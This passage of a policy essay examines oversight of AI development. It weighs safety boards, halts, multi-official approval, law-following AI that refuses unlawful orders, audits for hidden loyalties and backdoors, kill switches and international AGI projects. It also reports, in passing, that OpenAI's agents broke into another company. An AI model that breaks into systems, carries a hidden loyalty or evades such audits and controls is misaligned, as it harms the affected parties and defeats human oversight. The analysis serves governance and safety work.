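Access to secret information helped overseers only when they also had people who could analyse it. Rockefeller knew about the warrantless programme but could not ask a lawyer or an engineer about it. The privacy board and its staff could read classified case files, so the board was able to test the claim that phone records had stopped attacks. Technical staff also matter for compliance, because the 2009 alert list and the FBI's filtering tool both depended on software details that a judge would not see in a legal filing.

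Overseers could act on what they found more easily when they were independent of the president. Judge Walton had life tenure, so he could restrict the NSA without risking his job. Comey and Mueller could have lost their jobs, but Bush faced an election in eight months, and their resignations would have hurt him politically. In practice, the privacy board's members had neither job security nor political leverage, and the board lost its majority within a week of a new president taking office.

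The court could halt a programme, which gave it power over the NSA that the other bodies lacked. The privacy board called the phone records programme illegal in January 2014, but the NSA kept collecting until November 2015, when the new law took effect. Congress can stop a programme permanently, though it usually needs the president's signature to change the law. But a surveillance authority with an expiry date ends unless Congress votes to keep it. That gave opponents of Section 702 bargaining power in 2026, although the court's one-year approval postponed the effect of expiry.

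The Church Committee could inform the public more than any later body because it was willing to publish over a president's objection. The surveillance court can order the government to change a programme but depends on the executive to declassify the order. Wyden could probably have read the March ruling into the record without facing prosecution. In April, Tom Cotton, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned him of "consequences" during their dispute over the ruling, according to The Intercept's *Ron Wyden Is Pissing Off the NSA’s Biggest Backers* (2026).

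## Designing oversight for an exempt AI programme

The NSA's overseers often lacked expert staff, job security and the power to halt work. Congress could give all three to the overseers of an exempt AI programme before the programme begins.

Suppose Congress bans autonomous general AI for everyone except one new federal agency, the National AI Laboratory, which may hire contractors. Two sets of proposals cover much of what the law would need. The first is in Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, which covers how the US government could run such a project more safely but takes no position on whether it should. She wants the project to keep checking whether it is on course to control systems smarter than people, to stay able to give up the race, and to plan early for what follows success. Most of her measures aim to prevent accidents, and she treats power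 concentration as beyond her scope. The second set, three Senate bills from 2026, deals more with power by limiting how the Pentagon may use AI on people inside the United States.

The law might divide the work like this:

| Stage | Who decides | Who inspects | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding law | Congress and the president | Courts, if someone sues | Congress can refuse the exemption or let it expire |
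| Training | A safety board | The board's staff and a separate risk team | The board can block any large training run, and any engineer can halt one briefly |
| Access | A five-member panel, by three votes | An outside auditor | The panel can refuse a new group of users or a change to the model |
| Use | Agency heads, or a judge for the monitoring of people at home | The auditor and congressional committees | The judge can refuse a request, and the system can refuse an unlawful order |
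| Audit | The auditor chooses what to examine | The auditor's own engineers | A court can suspend the system at the auditor's request |
| Shutdown | The board or the president, or Congress by not renewing the law | The board and the auditor | Everything the Laboratory runs |

### The founding law

The exemption should name only the Laboratory, as the 1946 Act did with the Atomic Energy Commission, so that the Pentagon or the NSA could not build a rival system.

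Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to create a board of civilian technical experts with legal power to approve or block the project's main decisions. Its members would be appointed much as the president and Senate appoint the nuclear safety board, though that board can only make recommendations. The new board would rule on technical safety and leave strategy to others, partly to avoid becoming a new concentration of power.

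Those appointment rules left the nuclear board with one member, so the law should suspend new training whenever the AI board lacks a quorum. A president who wanted the programme would then have a reason to fill the seats. A hostile Senate could stop the programme by confirming nobody, but it could refuse to fund it anyway.

The exemption should also expire every few years, perhaps every three, unless Congress renews it. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one chamber of Congress cannot cancel an executive decision on its own. Congress would therefore have to pass a new law to end a programme that had no expiry date, and would need two-thirds of both chambers if the president vetoed it. If the exemption had an expiry date, the president would need a majority in both chambers to continue the programme. Every approval should lapse on the same day as the law, because surveillance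 under Section 702 has continued since that law expired.

### Training

Hastings-Woodhouse would require a board vote at four points: before the main training run, after it, before anyone uses the model inside the project, and before the model gains access to new systems, data or computing power. At each point the technical team would present a safety case, and a supermajority of the board would have to accept it. The team would have to show that the system was safe enough for the project to continue, so a lack of evidence would count against going ahead.

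A team separate from the people who manage the risk would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each vote. The roles would be split because deciding which risks are worth taking could distort people's estimates of how large the risks are. Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever computing power rose by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list of dangerous ones. The threshold for a report would be well below the threshold for a pause, so the leaders would have time to react.

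Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately through a duty officer. Extending the halt would require a written justification within about an hour, then approval from increasingly senior people, ending with the board. The duty officer would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Toyota's factory workers have a similar power to stop the production line. A halt at OpenAI in May 2026 might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face.

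A hostile employee could abuse the power to order a halt, so Hastings-Woodhouse also considers letting staff request a halt but not order one. But short halts would probably waste little time. As an invented example, if each of 500 engineers caused one needless one-hour halt every ten years, the Laboratory would lose about 50 hours a year, or 0.6% of its time.

Her limit on automated research would be a much greater burden. If AI made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it, so she wants a hard cap on the speed-up. She also thinks nobody can yet write a watertight safety case for systems much more capable than today's. She therefore expects a project that followed her rules would have to delay AGI.

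### Who may use or change the system

New instructions or further training could remove all of the model's refusals at once, so changing the model needs at least as much control as giving a new group of users access. The founding law could require three of five officials to approve either step.

Suppose each official has a 10% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. If one official decides alone, the chance of corrupt approval is 10%. The chance that at least three of five officials are corrupt is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or about 0.9%.

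If one leader appoints all five members, the risk returns to 10%, because a leader with a 10% chance of being corrupt could, if corrupt, pick five accomplices. If the leader appointed only two, a corrupt one would still need at least one of the other three to be corrupt, which has a 27% chance. The total risk would then be about 2.8%, assuming that an honest leader appoints honest people. A corrupt leader who appointed three would need nobody else, so no one person should choose as many members as an approval requires.

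American law makes this hard to arrange. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that congressional leaders cannot appoint officials who exercise executive power. The president would probably have to make some of the appointments from lists that others drew up. The National Academy of Sciences already keeps such a list for the nuclear safety board, but the president does not have to choose from it.

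### The same AI for Congress and the courts

The founding law could give legislators and judges the same model on the same day as the president, so that they would not have to check the president's AI with weaker tools. A judge could use it to check surveillance applications, and a committee could search a year of the Laboratory's records before a hearing. The minority party would need the same access as the majority, or one party could use the system against the other.

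Congress could use the Laboratory's AI remotely, but the executive might then read its questions or cut off its access. A copy of the AI on servers that Congress and the courts ran themselves would be harder to interfere with, though it would give thieves another target. The copy's operators would have to meet the Laboratory's security and safety rules.

Identical copies of a model would also share its flaws. If the model had a secret loyalty to the president, the copy advising a judge on the president's conduct would have it too. Congress could pay a second contractor for a different model, though this would add some accident risk.

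### A system that refuses unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes work, including government, should serve their principals only within the law. The paper uses the term "AI henchman" for a system that would break the law for its principal. A law-following agent would refuse to violate core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Current models can read and reason about ordinary legal language, so developers would not need to translate every statute into computer code.

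An agent that thinks an order is illegal should refuse by stopping work on the task, and the order should go automatically into a log that outsiders can read. The agent should not sabotage its operators or resist a shutdown, because that could itself cause accidents.

Someone has to interpret the law for the system. The executive branch normally follows the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, but a system that did the same would have taken part in the warrantless surveillance after 2001, because a lawyer in that office had approved it. If the system relied only on its own reading, the people who trained it would have great influence over what counted as lawful. It would be better for the system to refuse plainly illegal orders and send doubtful ones to a judge on call. The founding law could list the orders to refuse, such as those to keep legislators out of their chamber or detain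 a judge because of a ruling.

The system should also distinguish whether an order is lawful from whether anyone can be punished for giving it. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. That immunity protects the person who gave the order, but it does not make the order lawful.

Law-following AI is a much better defence against a leader who breaks the law than against one with enough support to change it. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. An AI system that checked only whether parliament had passed the Act would have obeyed the cabinet from then on. A system that also checked whether every member could attend and vote freely might have refused, because the government had arrested the Communist members or driven them into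 hiding. But if a freely elected parliament passed an oppressive law by proper means, a refusal would put the developers' judgement above the voters'.

Leaders can also keep their interpretation of the law secret. The Laboratory could train its systems to ignore secret executive opinions and rely on published law and on court orders, even secret ones. A secret memo could then not get a system to carry out an order it would otherwise refuse. A leader might still divide an unlawful plan into tasks that each look lawful, as Yoon's drone flights might have looked to the people who arranged them. Auditors would therefore need to examine related tasks together.

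### Published rules for the system's behaviour

Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents on how their models should behave. The Laboratory could publish similar rules on whom the system obeys, what it refuses and who can change the rules. Outsiders could then object to bad rules, and an engineer told to train the system to break a published rule would know that something was wrong. Some operational details would have to stay secret, but no secret annex should be able to override the published rules.

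The law should cite a dated version of these rules. Senator Elissa Slotkin's S. 4113, the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, does this with a Pentagon directive from January 2023. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, often cites a directive "or successor directive", so the Pentagon could change what the law required by issuing a new one. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive that Slotkin's bill cites, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

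Inspectors would also need to know that the model in use is the one they tested. They could keep a digital fingerprint of the model file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents and changes if anyone alters them. They would need fingerprints of the system's standing instructions too, because a new instruction can change what the system does without altering the model.

### What the Senate bills say about monitoring people

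| Bill | Limit on AI monitoring inside the United States | Main exceptions | What Congress learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin, S. 4113 | Needs an "individualized, articulable legal basis"; never solely to monitor protected speech | None; the bill's waiver does not reach this limit | Nothing specific about monitoring |
| Gillibrand, S. 4656 | Bars tracking, risk scores, dossiers and similar analysis of citizens and permanent residents | Cyber defence, specific threats to the military, and consent | Notice 15 days before the first use of this kind of AI, or 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances |
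| Coons and Reed, S. 4707 | Needs a warrant based on probable cause | Activities that follow "applicable provisions of law" | A yearly report until 2037 |

An exception in the Coons and Reed bill could undo its warrant requirement, which otherwise looks like the strictest limit. If another law already lets the Pentagon analyse someone's data without a warrant, the Pentagon could argue that it needs no warrant to analyse the data with AI. Slotkin's limit has no such exception, but it does not require a judge's approval, so the Pentagon's lawyers would be the first to decide whether the department had a legal basis.

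Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* describes the forbidden analysis in more detail than the other two bills. It would also bar the Pentagon from analysing purchased or leaked data when the main aim is to get round other legal protections. But its main limit would not protect a student on a visa, such as Rümeysa Öztürk, while the other two bills cover anyone in the country. A senior official would have to approve this kind of AI before its first use, after legal review and testing, and the system would have to keep records good enough for an investigation. Congress would receive notice of the deployment but would have no vote on it.

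Coons and Reed would also require a Pentagon official to complete a privacy assessment for systems that use certain personal data. Each system's technical and legal verification would remain valid for three years and would cover "substantially similar" variants. Three years is a long time for AI, because a few months of further training can change a model a great deal. An under secretary could also temporarily waive an updated legal review during a conflict or for a "compelling national interest", even for longer than a year.

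These bills bind only the Department of Defense, so Congress would have to extend them to cover a laboratory in another department. The HALO Act, another 2026 bill, would apply its privacy limits to Pentagon support for other agencies, according to MeriTalk. Unlike the other three bills, it has a whistleblower clause, which would protect people who report misuse of AI or violations of civil liberties and give them confidential and anonymous channels.

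None of the four has become law. Slotkin expected her text to go into the Senate's annual defence bill (NOTUS, *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*). The Senate Armed Services Committee approved that bill 18 to 9 (press release, *SASC Completes Markup of National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). The House passed its own version 216 to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). An earlier text from the House Armed Services Committee included a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents.

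Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) report in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that on 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards passing the defence bill in a package that would also keep the government open after 11 December. The leaders had not released the final text, so it was unclear which AI limits would survive. The previous year's defence act had created an AI Futures Steering Committee, but Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that senior Pentagon officials use it to make the department's own policy, so it is not an independent overseer.

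### Finding abuse and hidden loyalties

Suppose the system carries out 10,000 tasks and 20 of them are abusive. If an auditor examines 200 at random, each abusive task has a 2% chance of being in the sample. The chance of missing all 20 is about 0.98²⁰, or 67%, so the auditor has about a 33% chance of finding at least one. Auditing 1,500 tasks raises that to about 96%, because the chance of missing all 20 falls to about 0.85²⁰, or 4%.

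These figures assume that the auditor recognises every abuse in the sample. If the auditor recognises only half, the larger audit succeeds about 79% of the time. Rare abuses are also much harder to find, and a leader might need only two abusive tasks to ruin an opponent. If only two of the 10,000 tasks are abusive, auditing 1,500 finds at least one of them about 28% of the time.

Auditors can do better by looking first where abuse would matter most. If 500 of the tasks concern politicians, judges or journalists, and both abusive ones are among them, auditors who examine 200 of those 500 at random will find at least one about 64% of the time. With AI of their own, the auditors could screen every task and personally review only the suspicious ones.

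Auditors who sample the log cannot find a task that was never recorded there, just as the FBI's audits missed its uncounted searches. The Laboratory's computers should therefore send each entry directly to a store that the Laboratory does not control. Auditors could also compare the log with the Laboratory's use of computing power and ask about any use that the recorded tasks do not explain.

To check for a hidden loyalty, auditors could give the system thousands of paired requests that differ only in who benefits, such as a request to investigate a minister and the same request about an opposition leader. A consistent difference in its responses would be suspicious. This test would miss a loyalty that has a secret trigger, so auditors would also need access to the model itself, its training data and a record of who changed them.

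Gillibrand's bill would require major AI contractors to report poisoned training data within 72 hours and backdoors within seven days of discovering them. The Pentagon would then have seven days to tell Congress. This would help if a contractor's employee had planted a hidden loyalty in the model, but much less if the defense secretary had ordered it, because the reports go to the secretary's own department first. Contractors should also have to send a copy of each report to the auditor.

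Hastings-Woodhouse would give worried staff a channel that must resolve their concerns, not just record them. Three technical reviewers from outside the employee's chain of command would examine each case. The employee could have someone else speak for them to keep their name secret, and could appeal the decision. Existing law protects contractors who disclose "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, which is hard to prove when experts disagree about the risk. She suggests protecting staff who reasonably believe that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Staff would also need protection for reporting political abuse, such as an engineer who saw the system profiling a senator.

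### Closing the programme

Stopping the system should be easier than restarting it. Hastings-Woodhouse would let the president order an immediate halt to training without anyone else's agreement, and the board could also require one. A restart would need a new safety case and another vote. If Congress and the courts had their own copies, the president's order should not stop those, because a president could use it to disable his overseers. Only the board should be able to stop every copy.

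If Congress let the exemption expire, the Laboratory would have to delete its models and release its chips for other work while the board and the auditor watched. The board and the auditor could count the chips and check the electricity supply, but they could not prove that nobody had copied a model. The courts or the National Archives should keep the logs after the models are deleted, because a government that had abused the system would have every reason to delete both.

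### Secrecy, leaks, crises and captured overseers

Officials can publish the number of board votes, halts, refused orders and confirmed abuses without describing how the system works, although they will object that they cannot discuss a secret programme in public. The founding law could also require publication of each legal ruling after 90 days unless a judge found that a particular passage would cause serious harm. The executive would then have to persuade a judge before it kept a ruling secret, whereas in 2026 it could keep one secret by missing the deadline.

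More overseers also mean more people who might leak. Suppose each cleared person had a 0.1% chance of leaking each year. A programme with 10,000 staff would average ten leaks a year, and 200 overseers would add 0.2. This calculation understates the risk from overseers, since an overseer may see every part of the programme while most staff see one. Inspectors can reduce the risk by testing the model inside the data centre and taking no copy away. A trusted channel for complaints should also leave fewer people with a reason to go to the press.

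In a crisis, people could die while an agency waits for the panel to decide. The panel could approve defensive uses in advance, and agency heads could authorise others for a day or two before a review. A fast warning system can also help. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, an American system for urgent intelligence, begun in 1959, cut the time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour in its first year. But emergency authority should never cover the monitoring of legislators, judges or election officials, because a leader attempting a self-coup is likely to declare an emergency first. Training decisions are also less urgent, since large runs take weeks or months.

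A government in a race will say that every delay is a crisis. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes that a separate office judge how close China is, so that the people building the system cannot exaggerate the threat to win approval for faster work.

Overseers may also come to identify with the programme, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did. Fixed terms and a ban on later working for contractors would help. The shortage of experts is harder to fix, because the Laboratory would want to hire many of the same people. Hastings-Woodhouse would choose board members who understand catastrophic risks from AI, and she cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most did not know basic ideas about those risks. Experts who do know these ideas tend to be more worried, so supporters of the programme could complain that her requirement biases the board against it. A board that included some members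 who doubted the danger would be easier to defend, as long as those members could judge a safety case.

### What a president could still cancel

A president who controlled the executive branch and was willing to break the law could defeat many of these measures:

- **The safety board.** A president could dismiss its members or nominate nobody. The quorum rule would make further training unlawful, but someone would have to enforce it.
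- **The inspector general.** Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general for internal audits. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without the notice to Congress that the law required. A judge later ruled this unlawful but did not give them their jobs back.
- **The system's refusals.** The Laboratory's director could have engineers retrain the model. A changed fingerprint would reveal this only if an outsider could still check it.
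- **Reports to Congress.** Officials could send them late, leave things out or claim an emergency.
- **Protection for whistleblowers.** The executive could prosecute someone for disclosing secrets, and that person might wait years for a court to decide whether the law protected them.

A president would find it harder to cancel oversight measures controlled by people outside the executive branch. A president cannot dismiss a federal judge, renew an expired law without Congress or easily delete logs on servers that Congress controls. This is a good reason for the auditor to answer to Congress, with an inspector general only as an additional check.

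A technical lock could make some of these limits harder to ignore. Hastings-Woodhouse describes chips that would run only with a current licence, an idea that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, proposed mainly for export controls. RAND thinks such chips are possible but may take several years to develop. If a court had to renew the Laboratory's licences every 30 days, the system would stop when the law expired, even if the director wanted to continue. A president could still try to seize the licence keys or have engineers remove the lock. A foreign attacker could also shut the Laboratory down by disabling the court's computers, so the court would need a well-protected backup. That backup would hold a second set of keys that the president could try to seize.

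## A project owned by many governments

A president would find it harder to seize control of a national AI laboratory if other countries shared that control. Several proposals would keep a monopoly on autonomous general AI but divide control of it among governments. The most detailed is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty. Forethought calls it work in progress and does not currently plan to take it further.

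### Members and owners

Nine democracies would found the project. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the chip supply chain. Other countries could buy shares later. Forethought wants China to be one of them and would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely.

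Members would promise not to train models with more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's approval. Aguirre proposed the same number as a cap on everyone, but here it is the threshold above which the project would have a monopoly. Non-members that respected the limit would get some of the profits, restricted access to the models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that ignored the limit would lose all AI-related trade.

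The project would own the trained systems and hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to build them. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it would be far enough ahead to stop and test the systems. This is Aschenbrenner's "healthy lead" with more countries paying for it, but larger runs could also bring the danger sooner.

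### Who could win a vote

Votes depend on shares. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% is reserved for countries in good standing. The remaining 23% is for sale to countries, companies and individuals, but only countries can vote. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The draft treaty leaves out the founders' condition, an important omission because two-thirds of the votes would then be enough.

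Suppose the members vote on whether to deploy a new model, which is a major decision. The table assumes that the eight smaller founders hold equal shares, about 1.9% each, and that the reserved 10% carries votes.

| Who votes yes | Votes if countries own the 23% | Votes if companies own it | Result with the founders' condition | Result under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US alone | 52% | 67.5% | Fails | Passes only if companies own the 23% |
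| The US and five other founders | 61.4% | 79.7% | Passes only if companies own the 23% | The same |
| All nine founders | 67% | 87% | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone except four smaller founders | 92.5% | 90.3% | Fails | Passes |
| Everyone except the US | 48% | 32.5% | Fails | Fails |

Shares in the 23% carry no votes when companies own them, so the United States has 52 of the remaining 77 points. It would probably start in that position, because Forethought proposes selling the 23% in stages and unsold shares presumably can't vote. Under the draft treaty, the United States could then amend the treaty without any allies. With the founders' condition, it would need five allies, and the four chip-making countries could block an amendment by voting together.

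Even in its weakest position, the United States could block any major decision. Enforcing the project's agreements is a major decision, so the United States could stop the other members from enforcing them against it. Starting a training run is not listed as a major decision. The United States could order a larger run by itself, as long as the run fell within a general safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes.

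Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) deliberately limits the allies' influence. It argues that letting the US government run the project day to day makes the plan more feasible and less likely to be slowed by bureaucracy.

### The satellite precedent

The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States began in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions needed 12.5 points on top of the American share, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 points, so the Europeans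 could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. The network reached every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

The United States later gave up much of its control. The 1964 terms were temporary and required the United States to call negotiations on permanent ones. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and moved management from an American company to Intelsat.

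Forethought's treaty would also be temporary, lasting until 2045 or five years after the project builds AGI, whichever comes first. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, which gave Washington a reason to accept weaker terms later, but AGI could make the American lead grow. Five years might then be long enough for the allies to lose all their bargaining power, and Forethought accepts that a more dominant United States might be less willing to give up influence. Intelsat also did not have to share military secrets, because armed forces built their own satellite systems.

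### Stopping the host from taking over

Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six founders agreed.

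These measures are meant to prevent an American takeover, but the United States would control the buildings and the power supply for its half. Its engineers might disconnect a kill switch before anyone in Tokyo or The Hague could use it. A model must also be decrypted to run, so whoever controls the machines would have a chance to copy it. Still, a president who attempted a takeover could lose half the computing power and face a Dutch embargo on chip-making machines. That threat would work best early on, before the United States had all the chips it needed.

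The founders would also have to agree on who can use the switches. If any one government could stop the project, a hacker or blackmailer would need to compromise only one. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a system in which each country regularly sends a signed message and the data centres run only while enough messages arrive. If there were nine founders and the data centres needed four messages, stopping the project would take six founders withholding theirs, and the United States could keep it running with the support of three others.

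### Do more governments mean less concentration?

Forethought expects a coalition to be safer than one country because each member fears the others and will demand checks. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) adds that if one government becomes more authoritarian, the others can oppose it.

Whether the other founders would oppose misuse of the system depends on how independent they are. Suppose, with invented figures, that the United States wants to misuse it in a way that needs the agreement of five of the eight other founders. If each has a 10% chance of agreeing, independently, the chance that at least five agree is about 0.04%. If American threats over trade or defence raise each founder's chance to 50%, the chance that at least five agree rises to 36%. Most of the eight rely on American military protection, so the higher estimate may be more realistic in a crisis.

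Allies may also collude. In 2013 the Guardian reported that Britain had agreed in 2007 to let the NSA keep and analyse data its surveillance had swept up on British citizens. Governments that share a powerful system could do each other similar favours.

A founder can also stop being a democracy. If Yoon's martial law had succeeded in South Korea, he would have been eligible for a founder's vote and a kill switch. The other founders could outvote a small one, but they could do much less about an authoritarian United States. Forethought is reluctant to give authoritarian states formal power, and cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people said rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries likely to join the project. It would still let China buy votes, because leaving China out could lead to a race or a conflict. If China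 bought 15 of the 23 points on sale, it and the United States would have 67% of the votes, enough to pass major decisions under the draft treaty without any ally.

Forethought itself raises the best objection. It thinks the first AGI project might become a world government in practice, and that outsiders would find a consortium harder to restrain than a single country. The consortium would have more military power, could control the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer rivals outside. A consortium could therefore concentrate power in the world more than a single country's project would, even if dividing control among members made power less concentrated inside the project.

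Citizens would be further from the decisions too. A German voter could help to vote out the German government, but that government would hold only about 2% of the project's votes. National courts often can't hear claims against international organisations, which usually have legal immunity. Intelligence agencies customarily need an ally's permission to pass on its secrets, so a German parliamentary committee might learn less about this project than about a German one.

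Forethought replies that avoiding a dictatorship matters most. Going from one ruler to a coalition that represents a hundred million people increases the number represented by eight orders of magnitude, and including everyone else adds only one or two more. But the people represented do not share power equally, and one president would control 52% of the votes.

When Forethought compared a single Western project with several, it pointed out that the leaders of a single project can abandon its internal checks, while companies have to keep competing to survive. Sharing the project among nine governments would make the checks harder to abandon but would not restore the competition. Forethought now tentatively prefers an international project to the other options it considers feasible, though it still worries that such a project would concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies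 would.

### MAGIC: one laboratory for the world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) go further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposing only one advanced AI facility for the whole world. Member states would forbid all other training runs above a suggested limit of 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Forethought's figure. The laboratory would be in a neutral country such as Singapore, with its sensitive systems cut off from the internet. Narrow AI would remain legal everywhere.

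MAGIC's plan is better for avoiding accidents than Forethought's larger training runs. MAGIC would start with systems about as capable as GPT-4, redesign them until researchers could prove them safe, and only then build slightly more capable ones. If the proof failed, work would stop. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that a single laboratory might make slower progress on safety, and suggest that a network of fewer than ten laboratories might do better.

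The proposal includes no voting rules, so it is unclear who could stop a director or a group of powerful members from misusing the system. Staff would work in separate compartments and could go to prison for revealing secrets. They would also sign agreements not to do similar work elsewhere, although the ban would make most such work illegal anyway. The proposal cites the Manhattan Project as evidence that a large project can keep secrets, which is an odd example because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Singapore would be less able than the United States to exploit the laboratory, but also less able to defend it against a great power.

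Governments could also share a project without having a monopoly. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that mid-sized economies build frontier AI together so that they don't depend on the United States, which has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, or China, which has 15%. That would give the two leaders a rival, but it would also add another developer that could have an accident.

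### A halt with no exempt builder

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty that would bar anyone from building superintelligence until it was safe. Each government promises not to build it and to stop everyone else in its territory from doing so. The treaty bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter.

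The treaty's technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety tests. These exceptions are for activities rather than governments, and the United States and China could each veto them. The halt might eventually end with a globally monitored development project, which would raise the same questions about voting and hosting as Forethought's.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They argue that the current path is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. That is a good argument against building superintelligence, but the treaty leaves existing models in use, and governments could still use them to monitor their critics.

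If every state complied, nobody would have an accident with a more powerful new system. The main danger would be a secret state project. Better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to about a third each year, so a training run that takes 10²⁴ operations today might take 4 × 10²² in three years. The treaty therefore restricts research into those methods too. It also assumes that governments act before anyone trains a dangerous system. OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company by July 2026, so a treaty signed now might have to limit running existing models as well as training new ones. That would require more intrusive inspections.

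### Companies with shareholders everywhere

Bostrom would leave AGI to one or more companies and encourage people and governments around the world to buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The host government could regulate a company or shut down its work, but would promise not to nationalise it. Powerful people in many countries would then have a personal financial interest in keeping the company independent, and rival states would have somewhat less reason to race.

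He argues that this would be fairer than an American state project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and values near 1 mean very few people own everything, he puts the state project at 0.96 and global share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. Both are extremely unequal, and owning shares is different from controlling a company. In Bostrom's example, shares carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, depending on their class. If a company's founders held 1,000 of the 1,000-vote shares and the public held 500,000 one-vote shares, the founders would own 0.2% of the shares but have two-thirds of the votes. Bostrom would prefer votes to be widely spread as well.

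He takes no side on whether there should be one company or several. A single company could pause more easily, but the host government might have to refuse licences to its competitors. That would create a state-protected monopoly with foreign shareholders. They could sell their shares in protest but could not stop the host government from giving the company orders.

| Proposal | Who could misuse the system | Who could stop them | Accident risk |
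|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's international project | The US government, alone or with allies | Any four founders, on major decisions; whoever can use the kill switches | Fewer builders, but larger training runs and perhaps a race with China |
| MAGIC | The director or the most powerful members | Unclear without voting rules | Low if the ban holds and the laboratory stays cautious |
| The halt agreement | A state that cheats, or one that abuses its monitoring powers | Inspectors and other member states | Lowest if everyone complies; a secret project might be careless |
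| Open global investment | Executives, controlling shareholders or the host government | The host government, other shareholders, courts and any rival companies | Higher with several racing companies; lower with one that is willing to pause |
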